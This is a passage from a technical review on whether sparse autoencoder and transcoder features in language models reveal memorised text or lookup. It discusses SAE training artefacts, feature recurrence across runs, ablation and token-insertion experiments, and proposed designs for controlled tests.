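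Their results on passages with shuffled tokens also suggest that general knowledge helps memorisation. Five of the six models tested memorised normal passages more easily than shuffled ones. If a model stored each passage under a unique key, a shuffled passage should be easy to identify because its token sequences are unusual. Models that had trained for longer also memorised more, even when the researchers repeated the new passages the same number of times.

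General features could also explain why memorised text is hard to remove. The researchers applied three removal methods to GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, and then varied the prompts by moving their start or end or replacing words with similar ones. After two of the methods, the share of passages that the model could reproduce in full rose from 22% with the original prompts to 56% when they tried all the variants. The model had many chances to succeed, with about 1,000 variants per passage, but each success shows that the text was still in the model. Tests of SAE-based suppression should include such variants, because suppressing a feature tied to the exact prompt might stop the model from reciting the text after that prompt but not after altered ones.

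*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Pythia, gives some evidence that memorisation can be more localised. It reports that changing a small set of influential parameters, mostly in the lower attention and MLP layers, removed memorisation from the finished model. This agrees with the low values of $R$ in some early components. Unless those parameters matter little for other text, the result does not conflict with the idea that memorised text relies on general features.

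Researchers could test that idea more directly by training one SAE on activations from both of the nearly identical Pythia copies. If a feature fired on a memorised passage in the copy trained on it but not in the control, it would reflect something the model learned from that passage. Suppose the SAE was wide enough to find such features for frequently repeated passages, but found none for other passages the model could recite. That would support the view that the model uses general features to recite those other passages.

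## Features that fire on one training example

If a feature fires on only one training document, the model may have memorised that document. But an SAE is also a network trained on text, so the SAE may itself have memorised the document. In that case, the feature is not evidence of what the model stores.

### How an SAE can memorise an example by itself

An SAE needs a spare feature to memorise an example, and wide dictionaries have many. Dorrell proved that one feature per data point is optimal at unlimited width, which is a reason to expect very narrow features as a dictionary grows. A dedicated feature reduces the total loss more when its example is repeated, just as it does for a common token. If the SAE's training text contains 1,000 copies of a document, a feature for that document reduces the loss on all 1,000.

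Bricken and colleagues' 2023 training method also copied individual examples directly into the dictionary. Some features stop firing during training, and a ReLU feature that never fires can't learn, so the team reset these features at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000. To do this, which they called resampling, they measured the SAE's loss on 819,200 activations and picked one for each silent feature, with probability proportional to the square of the loss. An activation with ten times the usual loss was 100 times as likely to be picked. They then pointed the feature's encoder and decoder vectors along the chosen activation and set the feature's bias to zero.

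A reset feature starts as a copy of one activation, usually one that the SAE reconstructs badly, such as a token in an unusual document. The last reset came a tenth of the way through training, so about 7.4 billion later activations could still change the feature. But if the feature's threshold rises until only that document activates it, it stops learning unless another copy of the document appears, because Bricken and colleagues used each activation only once. They don't report how often this happened.

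Some later SAEs instead use an auxiliary loss, which trains silent features to reconstruct what the active ones miss. In the version Gerasimov and colleagues used, a feature counts as silent after 20 batches, or about 164,000 tokens, without firing. A feature that fires once per million tokens has about an 85% chance of not firing in that many tokens, so the auxiliary loss would keep training it to reconstruct other poorly reconstructed activations. This method also directs spare features to unusual data, but probably makes it harder for a feature to stay dedicated to one rare document.

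### A transcoder that memorises what the network computes by rule

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructed a case in which the underlying network has certainly not memorised anything. He used a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reads a layer's input and predicts its output, so it imitates the layer's computation. The layer in this case computes the absolute value of each number in a list:

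$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each input number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. On these data, the transcoder learned almost exactly the network's own features, one for the positive part of each number and one for the negative part.

Olah then made 5% of the inputs identical. The repeated point $p$ has a 1 in each of the first three positions and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder now learned a feature that contributes

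$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(a\,p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output, so it fires on $p$ and produces $p$. The features for the first three numbers also changed, so that they no longer fired on $p$. Olah calls the new feature a datapoint feature, but only the transcoder has it. The network treats $p$ like any other input.

Olah doesn't give the losses of the two solutions, but a simplified calculation shows why memorising can give a lower loss. Suppose each active feature adds $\lambda$ to the loss, which is roughly how the penalty in his experiment works. On $p$, the general solution uses three features and the memorising solution uses one, and both give the right output. If $p$ makes up a share $\rho$ of the data, memorising lowers the average loss by $2\lambda\rho$.

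Memorising makes the transcoder worse on other inputs. One way to silence the first feature on $p$ is to change it from $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ to $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_3)$, with similar changes to the second and third. But if the only non-zero number is $x_2 = -0.6$, the first and third features now fire at 0.3 when they should be silent. If each number is non-zero with a small probability $d$, such mistakes add about $d/4$ to the average squared error and $3d\lambda$ to the penalty. Memorising is then the better solution when

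$$2\lambda\rho > (1-\rho)\,d\left(\tfrac{1}{4} + 3\lambda\right)$$

With $d$ = 1% and $\lambda$ = 0.1, this happens once $p$ makes up more than about 2.7% of the data. Training may find an adjustment that increases the loss less, which would lower the threshold. When the penalty is weak, the right-hand side hardly depends on it, so the outcome depends on the product of penalty strength and repetition. When Olah varied both, he also found that their product controlled whether the transcoder memorised, and that memorising required some of each.

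His proposed remedy is to compare Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the network, the first output depends only on the first input. The datapoint feature makes each of the first three outputs depend on all three inputs. With $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, for example, lowering the first input from 1 to 0.8 lowers the feature's contribution to all three outputs to 0.8. Jacobian matching penalises this by adding a multiple of

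$$\lVert J_{\text{layer}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$$

to the loss, which is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. Computing the full tables would be very expensive, so Olah compared their effects on random vectors, which gives an equivalent penalty on average. The datapoint feature disappeared, although the features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted.

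Olah describes the note as very preliminary. He points out that a transcoder might reduce the penalty by using features with large weights that barely fire, and that superposition probably blurs the Jacobian in a real model, so an exact match may not be desirable. The remedy doesn't transfer directly to SAEs, because they reconstruct activations and have no layer computation to match. The cause of the problem still applies to them, since they also train on repeated data with a pressure towards sparsity.

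Such mismatches can have causes other than repeated data. In another toy model, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that transcoders spanning several layers could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of single-step ones that gave the same answers.

### Whether features recur between training runs

If a feature is an accident of an SAE's random starting point, an SAE with a different starting point probably won't have it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained nine SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the same layer of Pythia 160M. For every two SAEs, they paired the features of one with those of the other to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder pattern and once by decoder vector. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine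 similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

The first two SAEs shared only 42% of their features, and about 35% of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared 30%. The overlap was lower for wider SAEs and higher after longer training. It was also higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, which may partly explain why Leask and colleagues found matches for 94% of the features in a much narrower SAE.

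The rarest features had no match in any other SAE, while the most common ones recurred in all of them. Between these extremes, many unmatched features fired more often than shared ones. Unmatched features can also be easy to explain. One fired on formal language in disclaimers, licensing terms and court documents, and its explanation scored 0.91 out of 1. The most similar feature in the second SAE, with a similarity of only 0.27, responded to punctuation and short connecting words. A researcher could easily take a feature like the legal one for a memory of legal text, even though a second training run didn't reproduce it.

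Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature recurred across runs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. About 8% were still unstable after training on 10 billion tokens. Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Even 0.18% is 1,800 firings per million tokens, far more than a feature specific to a single document would have.

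Recurrence reveals a difference between trained and random weights that explanation scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, but many features still had good explanations.

The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The table shows the share of features that matched the reference for Gemma 2 2B, under Paulo and Belrose's matching rule.

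| SAE training tokens | ReLU SAE | BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

The smaller SAEs often reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, so good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found reproducible features. Ghosh and colleagues don't report rare features separately in their main results. A feature that fires once per million tokens would fire about five times in the smallest sample and 500 times in the full one, so rare features may account for part of the difference.

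Ghosh and colleagues also tried selecting activations that lie far apart instead of choosing them at random. An exact duplicate is at distance zero from its copy, so this method should leave out many duplicates and might reduce how many features the SAE creates for repeated text. But it also tends to select unusual activations, which could lead the SAE to create features for single strange examples. They didn't test either effect.

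### What recurrence can't settle

Even a feature that appears in every run may come from the SAEs' training data. Paulo and Belrose's nine SAEs for Pythia were all trained on the same text in the same order, and so were the 96 SAEs for GPT-2. If the text contained 1,000 copies of a document, creating a feature for it would have lowered every SAE's loss. In the absolute-value example, too, memorising lowers the loss whatever the initial weights, so several transcoders trained on the same data could easily learn the same false feature.

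Training a second SAE on different text removes this problem, but that SAE is unlikely to learn a feature for a document that is not in its training data, even if the model has memorised the document. A missing feature would therefore be only weak evidence that the model has not memorised it.

A recurring feature may also reflect a property of the model unrelated to memorised documents. Neel Nanda replicated Bricken and colleagues' work on another one-layer model and found that more than half of his SAE's features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these had almost the same encoder pattern, and on one input 95% of them fired together. The pattern reappeared from other random starting points, which suggested that it came from the model, but Nanda couldn't interpret it.

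Real features can also fail to recur. Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial data in which 20 of 100 known features lay in one plane. SAEs learned roughly the right plane, but each feature they learned for it recurred only about 25% of the time. The examples that Henighan and colleagues' smallest networks memorised also lay in a plane. Those examples should be easier to recover because only one was present at a time, whereas the artificial data often combined several features from the plane.

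*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* used a different test on features that fire very often, removing their directions from the activations and training a new SAE. Few new features of this kind formed, which suggests that the original ones came from the activations themselves. This test wouldn't work for many example-specific features, because such a feature's decoder vector may point along the document's entire activation. Removing that direction would leave the new SAE almost nothing to reconstruct for that document, so the feature would disappear whether the model or the first SAE had created it.

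### Memorised answers without a lookup table

A model can also memorise examples without a separate component for each one. *Reason to Rote* trained a small transformer on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had random wrong answers. Every digit of these 2,000 answers was wrong, so the model could learn them only by memorising them.

The model first learned to add. By step 4,000 of training, it gave the correct answer to nearly all the sums with wrong labels, even though it had never seen those correct answers. It began to memorise the wrong labels after step 5,000. The finished model still computed the correct answer before producing the memorised one. In the third of its four layers, the researchers could read the first digit of the correct answer on about half of the mislabelled sums, and the first digit of the memorised answer on only about 10%. After the last layer, the memorised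 answer had almost completely replaced the correct one.

To test whether the model looked up memorised answers, the researchers disabled the attention heads that carried particular digits of the input. If the model used the whole sum as a key to a stored answer, losing any digit should have made retrieval fail. Disabling the heads for the leading digits severely damaged correct addition but had a smaller effect on the memorised answers. Disabling those for the second digits damaged the memorised answers about as much but hardly affected addition. The memorised answers therefore seem to have depended partly on many pieces of the input.

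The researchers also compared neurons before and after memorisation. The training data gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. One neuron normally responded strongly to sums between 7,000 and 9,000, but after memorisation its activation on this sum fell from 2.07 to 0.18. Its general pattern of responses stayed much the same. When the researchers restored the earlier activations of neurons in the higher layers, the model lost most of its memorised answers but still added correctly.

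The models thus stored exceptions as small changes to neurons that also served the general rule, so a lack of neurons dedicated to single examples isn't evidence against memorisation. The same is probably true of a lack of example-specific features, but the researchers didn't train any SAEs. If many neurons change slightly on one sum, those changes form a direction that appears only on that sum, and a wide SAE could learn a feature for it. The models were also small, and memorising a wrong answer differs from memorising a passage of text.

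Some evidence points to shared storage in language models too. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* reports that disabling a single attention head removed memorisation in the smaller Pythia models. One head can carry many separate directions, but this result is hard to reconcile with the model using a separate component for each passage.

### Including or leaving out one document

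The most decisive test would change the model's training data while keeping the SAE's training data fixed. Researchers would need two copies of a model that differ only in whether they were trained on a particular document, much like Huang and colleagues' two copies of Pythia. They would then train an SAE on each copy, using the same text in the same order and including the document both times.

| Does the SAE learn a feature for the document? | Likely source |
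|---|---|
| Only for the model trained on the document | The model's training |
| For both models | The SAE's training, or a general feature that the document happens to activate |
| For neither model | Unclear, since the model may have memorised the document without such a feature |

A better design would use many documents, because small differences in training can change which features an SAE learns. A random selection of the documents would go into the model's training data, and all of them would appear equally often in the SAE's. Suppose the SAE has features for 40 of 100 documents the model was trained on and for 35 of 100 it was not. Most of the features would then come from the SAE's training. If the numbers were 40 and 2, most would come from the model's training. This design needs only one model, since the documents left out of its training serve as the control.

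Researchers could also vary how often each document appears in the model's training set and in the SAE's. Features that fire on one example should become more common as the number of copies in the model's data rises if they come from the model, but should depend on the number of copies in the SAE's data if they come from the SAE.

No published study appears to have run this experiment with SAEs, but researchers could do so by training SAEs on existing models. *Hubble* (2025) trained eight language models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. It inserted texts, such as book passages and biographies, into the training data of half the models, choosing at random which texts to insert and how often.

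Removing text from an existing training set is less reliable. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found 1,000 sequences that OLMo-2-1B, an open language model, had memorised. The researchers removed every exact copy from the training data and retrained the model, which could still reproduce a significant fraction of the sequences. Near-copies may have remained in the data, or the model may have predicted the text from general patterns. An experiment with SAEs should therefore use new documents that don't closely resemble anything else in the training data.

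Those documents would also have to appear many times. Peng and colleagues, reviewing research on verbatim memorisation, conclude that most sequences in large-scale training probably leave no detectable trace of memorisation. If the model saw each document only once, the experiment would probably find no difference, even if models store frequently repeated documents as separate directions.

A clear difference between the documents would show that training on a document gave the model a new way to represent it. The model might still use that representation only to recognise the document, and produce the text itself by other means.

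## What interventions reveal about a token-specific feature

An SAE can learn a token-specific feature that the model never uses, and ablation can test for this. Cho and colleagues ablated token-specific features across 208 layers, in seven combinations of model and SAE family. In most layers, the model became less likely to predict the feature's token. So the model does use these features, though not necessarily to look anything up.

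### How the ablation works

If feature $i$ fires with value $f_i(x)$ on an activation $x$, the ablation replaces the activation with

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\, d_i$$

and runs the rest of the model on $x'$. At the end, the model gives every vocabulary item a raw score, called a logit, which it converts into a probability. If $z_t$ is the logit of the feature's own token, the damage is

$$\Delta = z_t(x') - z_t(x)$$

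averaged over the positions where the feature fires in 4,096 passages of web text. A drop of 0.1 reduces the token's odds against all others by about 10%.

A model predicts the next token at each position, so for a feature that fires on " river", the experiment measures how strongly the model predicts a second " river" immediately after the first, which is rarely the right continuation. This tests whether the token's identity still reaches the output, not whether the model can still recall facts about rivers.

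Subtracting anything from an activation might do some harm, so Cho and colleagues also ablated control features. These came from the same SAE, weren't token-specific and had an average strength within a factor of two of the token-specific features' average. For each layer, they tested whether ablating the token-specific features lowered their token's logit more than ablating the controls did, and corrected for the 208 such tests.

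### Damage to the output

The drop was significant in 178 of the 208 layers. The last column of the table shows how often the token kept roughly the same rank after the ablation.

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Median change in logit | Token stays within twice its former rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 70.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68.0% |
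| Gemma 2 9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 90.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 95.5% |

Many of these effects are tiny. In Gemma 2 2B with GemmaScope, the effect was significant at every layer, but the median reduction in the token's odds was only 0.24%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the median reduction was 31%.

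The controls had almost no effect, with median changes between 0 and −0.0012. This may be partly because Cho and colleagues measured them where the token-specific feature fires. An SAE feature is inactive at most positions, so there would often have been no control activation to remove. It is unclear from the paper whether the controls had to be active. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used stricter controls, which fired at the same position as the feature being tested and had decoder vectors of similar length. Removing these controls changed the logit by a median of 0.02 to 0.13, depending on the layer, while removing features tied to a few related tokens changed it by 0.8 to 7.1. They measured each feature on the text where it fires most strongly, which makes the effects larger than an average over all text, but removing such a feature still did more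 than removing an arbitrary one.

In the Gemma 2 models, the damage was greater in later layers. With GemmaScope on the 2B model, the average drop was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. With BatchTopK, the average drop rose from 0.006 to 0.182.

Part of this growth may follow from how the researchers chose the features. Gemma 2 uses the same vector $e_t$ to represent a token at its input and to score that token at its output. The decoder-based detector picks features whose decoder vectors point towards $e_t$. If we ignore the normalisation before the output, removing such a feature directly lowers the token's logit by

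$$f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_t)$$

and near the end of the model, few layers remain that could change the result.

Llama 3.1 8B uses separate vectors for input and output, so this direct effect should be weaker there. Its average drop was largest in layer 1, at 1.83, and had fallen to 0.11 by layer 30. This fits the explanation, although the two models differ in other ways too.

Cho and colleagues tested whether alignment with the token's embedding explains the whole effect. In five layers of Gemma 2 2B, they found 315 control features whose cosine with the embedding was within 0.02 of a token-specific feature's. The controls' median change was close to zero, compared with −0.0032 for the token-specific features. This suggests that alignment alone doesn't explain the whole effect, provided the controls were active.

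However, the typical token-specific feature had no close match in the four Llama layers tested, and its nearest controls typically differed from it by 0.51 in cosine. Even these poorly matched controls lowered the logit by an average of 1.32 in layer 1, compared with 1.91 for the token-specific features. The researchers accept that alignment explains some of the effect.

### Disruption of later layers

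To measure effects inside the model, Cho and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activation to rank tokens as if the model had stopped there. They said a layer "anchors" a later one if ablating the earlier layer's token-specific features significantly changed the later layer's ranking. With GemmaScope and BatchTopK, 92–100% of layers anchored at least one later layer. With LlamaScope, only 31% of layers did in Llama 3.1 8B, mostly in the first ten, and 34% did in DeepSeek-R1.

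Ablations in early layers caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption as those in late layers. If the total adds up the changes in every later layer, as its name suggests, much of this difference arises because early layers have more layers after them. In a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has about nine times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter. Only the ratio of 16, for BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, is clearly larger than this would produce. The result still shows that early changes spread through the model, but not that each later layer depends more on early features than on late ones.

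### Why SAE families give different results

The last column of the table also uses the logit lens. A token that ranked 40th before the ablation counts as recovered if it ranks 80th or better afterwards. The recovery rate was 96–98% for LlamaScope features and 62–71% for GemmaScope features on the Gemma 2 models. Gemma 3 1B is an exception at 91%, although BatchTopK on the same model gave 68%.

Cho and colleagues interpret high recovery as a sign that other features compensate for the missing one. But they take the ranking at the same layer as the ablation, before any later layer has run. Recovery therefore measures whether the rest of the activation already identifies the token. For example, if an SAE had two features for " river" and the researchers removed one, the other could still identify the token.

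A feature can have high recovery and still matter to the model's final output. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest recovery rate and also by far the largest median drop in the final logit. Its recovery rate may be high because a token that starts in the bottom half of the ranking can't fall to twice its rank. In a model with separate input and output vectors, the logit lens may rank the current token low in early layers, which would make recovery look high whatever the SAE does.

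The experiments used LlamaScope only on Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1, and the other SAE families only on different models. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the difference between families as holding on the same base model. The effect of the SAE family can't be separated from the effect of the model in these experiments, and the features of the Llama models might be more redundant under any SAE.

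Two experiments within Gemma models tested whether the activation function, the rule that decides which features fire, explains differences between SAEs. The first matched 627 pairs of features that GemmaScope and BatchTopK SAEs had learned for the same token in the same layer. Ablating the feature moved the token's rank by an average of 278 places with BatchTopK and 196 with GemmaScope, which uses JumpReLU. The second compared TopK and JumpReLU SAEs of equal width on layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B. This time JumpReLU had the larger effect, at 311 places compared with 200 for TopK.

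If limiting the number of active features, as TopK and BatchTopK do, made each one more important, both comparisons should have shown an effect in the same direction. Cho and colleagues therefore consider other differences in training as possible explanations, such as the text, the dictionary width, the length of the decoder vectors and LlamaScope's conversion after training. But neither experiment included LlamaScope, so the results can't show what makes it different.

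The second result also depends on the measure. A further test on layer 1 used the logit instead of the rank. With 25 active features per token, ablating a token-specific feature in a TopK SAE lowered the logit by 0.152, compared with about 0.04 for JumpReLU. With 100 active features, the drop for TopK was only 0.036. This makes sense because an SAE that can use fewer features has to put more information into each. The size of an ablation effect therefore partly reflects how many active features the researcher chose to allow.

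The SAEs differed most on common words. GemmaScope and BatchTopK affected a similar number of later layers in 93% of pairs for code and mathematics tokens, but in 29% of pairs for function words. At layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, ablating the feature for "al" lowered the logit by 0.38 in one SAE and 2.72 in the other. The researchers recommend repeating the ablations whenever the SAE changes. They list as limitations that the families differ in many ways at once and that the effects were weaker in Gemma 3 1B, and they leave longer strings to future work.

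### Why necessity doesn't imply lookup

Suppose one network adds by rule and another has memorised every sum in its training set, including 27 + 15. A researcher gives both networks this sum and removes the information that the first number ends in 7. Both fail, because the first network can no longer apply its rule and the second can no longer retrieve the memorised sum. The failure therefore doesn't show whether a network is applying a rule or recalling an answer.

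The same applies to a feature for " river", because a model needs the word's identity to predict its plural, translate it or recall a particular river, whether it does so by rule or by lookup. Ablating the feature is nearly as likely to lower the logit in one case as in the other, so a drop is little evidence of memorisation. Feature absorption is another problem, because a token-specific feature may also carry general content that the ablation removes.

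The size of an ablation's effect doesn't identify stored knowledge either. Across the features Cho and colleagues grouped by meaning, ablation lowered the logit by an average of 0.522 for numbers and 0.220 for function words, but only 0.070 for proper nouns. A model has to store more separate facts about names than about words like "the", so if the effect reflected retrieval of stored facts, names should probably have been near the top.

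The feature for "al" is a more likely case of lookup. Neuronpedia's explanation for the GemmaScope version is "the word et", which suggests that the feature fires on "et" and completes the stored phrase "et al." by promoting "al". But layer 22 is close to the end of a 26-layer model, so earlier layers may already have predicted "al". The feature would then represent the result of their lookup, and removing it would still lower the logit for "al".

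### Inserting tokens instead of removing features

Another way to intervene is to change the text and see whether a feature fires. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* used this method to test features that seem to represent reasoning. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, the researchers selected the 100 features that best distinguished written-out reasoning from ordinary web text. They then found the tokens on which each feature fired most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary passages.

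The passages were 64 tokens long. In the simplest version, the researchers put three of the feature's top tokens at the start, spread them through the passage or replaced random words with them. Other versions inserted pairs or triples of tokens, or tokens along with the words that usually come before them. The researchers measured the effect with Cohen's $d$, the rise in average activation divided by the standard deviation. They counted a feature as at least weakly token-driven if its highest $d$ was at least 0.2.

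Between 45% and 90% of the features met this standard in the main experiments, and as few as 43% did in the Gemma 2 models. The standard is lenient. If activations are normally distributed, a $d$ of 0.2 means that a random altered passage activates the feature more strongly than a random original one only about 56% of the time. At 0.8, the threshold for a strong effect, the figure is 71%. Between 23% and 66% of features reached that level in the main experiments, but no more than 8% did in Gemma 2. Taking the best result from several insertion methods also raises the counts.

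The mean can make the effect look more complete than it is. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, inserting tokens raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. A few features with very large activations probably dominate the mean.

Between 30% and 78% of the features were also highly token-dependent, meaning that more than half of their activation fell on their top 30 tokens. This measure and the insertion test can give different results. In layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, on a set of mathematics problems, only 32% of the features were highly token-dependent, but inserting tokens activated 90%. A feature can respond to a few inserted words and also fire on many others.

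The share of token-dependent features also varied with the dataset. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, 30% of the features selected on mathematics problems were highly token-dependent, compared with 73% of those selected on general questions. Most of the selected features differed between the two datasets.

For features that the insertions hardly affected, the researchers asked another language model to find counterexamples. It wrote non-reasoning passages that might activate the feature, and reworded reasoning passages so that they might not activate it. None of the 248 features examined in the main experiments qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

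The paper also gives a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour such tokens. Suppose reasoning text produces the activation

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction for a recurring token such as "wait", and $g$ is a random vector with an average squared length of 1, spread evenly over $m$ other directions. Even with a perfect dictionary, the sparsity penalty reduces each feature's value by $\lambda/2$ and sets smaller values to zero. The token's feature keeps a value of $a - \lambda/2$, but the average squared length that survives from the rest is at most

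$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and $m = 100$, the token's feature keeps 64% of its squared length, while the rest keeps at most about 5%. The calculation assumes that reasoning varies randomly in every direction, which real reasoning presumably doesn't, but it shows how an SAE could retain the token and lose most of the reasoning that accompanies it.

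The researchers conclude that a difference in activation isn't enough to identify a reasoning feature. They don't rule out reasoning in the models, since it could be spread over many features. The experiment also doesn't show that the models look up answers, because inserting a token only tests what turns a feature on, while lookup depends on how later layers use the feature.

### Features for pairs of digits

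In arithmetic, a feature can be an entry in a lookup table and also part of a general method. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. A blog review of the paper describes a feature from the work on addition that fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The feature promotes answers ending in 5, and the review compares such features to a lookup table.

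The entry for 6 and 9 does not help with 7 and 8, so at the level of single digits this is memorised lookup. But the same entry applies to 162 of the 8,100 possible sums of two two-digit numbers, including 36 + 59 and 86 + 19. A table of final digits needs only 100 entries, or 55 if the order doesn't matter, and it gives the correct last digit for numbers of any length, including sums the model has never seen. School addition similarly combines a memorised table of single-digit sums with a rule for carrying.

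If the model had no other route to the last digit, removing the feature for 6 and 9 should impair its answers to all 162 two-digit additions with those final digits, but not to 36 + 58. A researcher who tested only 36 + 59 might conclude that the model had memorised that sum. Testing 86 + 19 would show that what it stored is the pair of final digits. A claim that the model uses lookup therefore has to specify what it looks up. In this case it has stored the sum of two digits, but it still has to combine the last digit of the answer with an estimate or calculation of the rest.

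The features belong to the transcoder, which only approximates the model, so confirming what they do requires tests on the model itself. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. The digit feature shows that such a mechanism is plausible, but not how common it is in models.

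### Testing whether a feature works in new contexts

A better test of lookup is to put a feature's content where a stored answer would not help. Lindsey and colleagues did something close to this with the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model might have memorised the whole completion, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

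The researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, which they had taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A memorised completion for Dallas couldn't produce this answer, so at least part of the model uses the state as an intermediate step. They also found a shortcut alongside this two-step route. The second step, from state to capital, is still a stored fact, because no rule gives the capital of Texas. The experiment rules out one large lookup as the only mechanism, but it is compatible with two smaller lookups.

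Reusing a component for a different task can also show that it is general. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small model to add six-digit numbers and worked out how it did so. They copied its attention heads and MLPs into a larger model, which they trained on 80% subtraction and 20% addition problems. The larger model used the copied parts for both tasks. This would be surprising if the parts held only a list of memorised sums, although the later training could have adapted them to subtraction.

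To test a token-specific feature, researchers could write a prompt with a rule that the model can't have memorised, such as a code in which "river" means 7 and "lake" means 4. They could then ask the model to decode "river", and replace the "river" feature with the "lake" feature at that word. If the answer changed from 7 to 4, the feature would be supplying the token's identity to a general mechanism. This result would apply only to the task tested, because the model might still use the same feature to look up facts about rivers.

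### Comparing memorised and unseen text

If a feature takes part in reciting a memorised passage, ablating it should do more damage there than in similar text the model hasn't seen. Let $\Delta$ now be the change in the log-odds of the correct next token. The useful quantity is the difference between two averages:

$$D = \overline{\Delta}_{\text{memorised}} - \overline{\Delta}_{\text{unseen}}$$

Suppose ablating a feature for "provided" lowers the log-odds by 0.3 in both a memorised licence and new legal text. $D$ is then zero, as expected if the feature only supplies the word's identity. If the drops were 2.0 in the licence and 0.3 in the new text, $D$ would be −1.7, and the feature would have a role in the memorised passage beyond supplying the word's identity.

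The test should use log-odds because models predict memorised text with more confidence. A drop of 1 in the log-odds lowers a probability of 99% to 97%, but one of 50% to 27%. Comparing probabilities could therefore make the feature seem less important in the memorised passage even if its effect on the log-odds was the same. The unseen text should also contain the same word in similar grammatical positions, with the feature firing at a similar strength.

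A feature for one of the passage's trigger tokens could be necessary for recitation while other parts of the model store the words that follow, so even a large difference wouldn't show that the feature stores the passage. To separate the trigger from the stored text, researchers would have to find which parts of the model respond to the feature.

### What later components read from the feature

The model's weights provide some of this information without any text. The method of Liu and Deng compares each feature with the parts of the model that surround it. With $w_i$ as the feature's encoder pattern, $e_t$ as the input vector of token $t$ and $o_t$ as its output vector, the two basic scores are

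$$w_i \cdot e_t \quad \text{(input)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad d_i \cdot o_t \quad \text{(output)}$$

The first score estimates how strongly the token turns the feature on, and the second estimates how strongly the feature promotes the token as the next output. The full method also applies the model's normalisation to the second score. A feature that scores highest on " river" for both carries the word's identity, while one that scores highest on "et" for input and "al" for output stores a pairing. This distinction is less clear in Gemma 2, where the two scores tend to agree because each token's input and output vectors are identical and the SAE's encoder and decoder vectors are closely aligned.

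In Llama 3.1 8B, features whose scores tie them to a few related input tokens are common in the early layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. Features tied to related output tokens are nearly absent from the earliest layers and make up more than half of the features in the last layer. These shares depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng set partly by inspection, but the pattern across layers changed little when they varied the thresholds. A token-specific feature in an early layer is therefore more likely to respond to the current word, while one in a late layer is more likely to contribute to a prediction.

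Two further scores describe how the next layer's attention uses the feature. An attention head compares a query, which represents what one position is looking for, with a key, which represents what another position offers. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce them, the match between feature $i$ as a query and feature $j$ as a key is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(d_i W_Q)\cdot(d_j W_K)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

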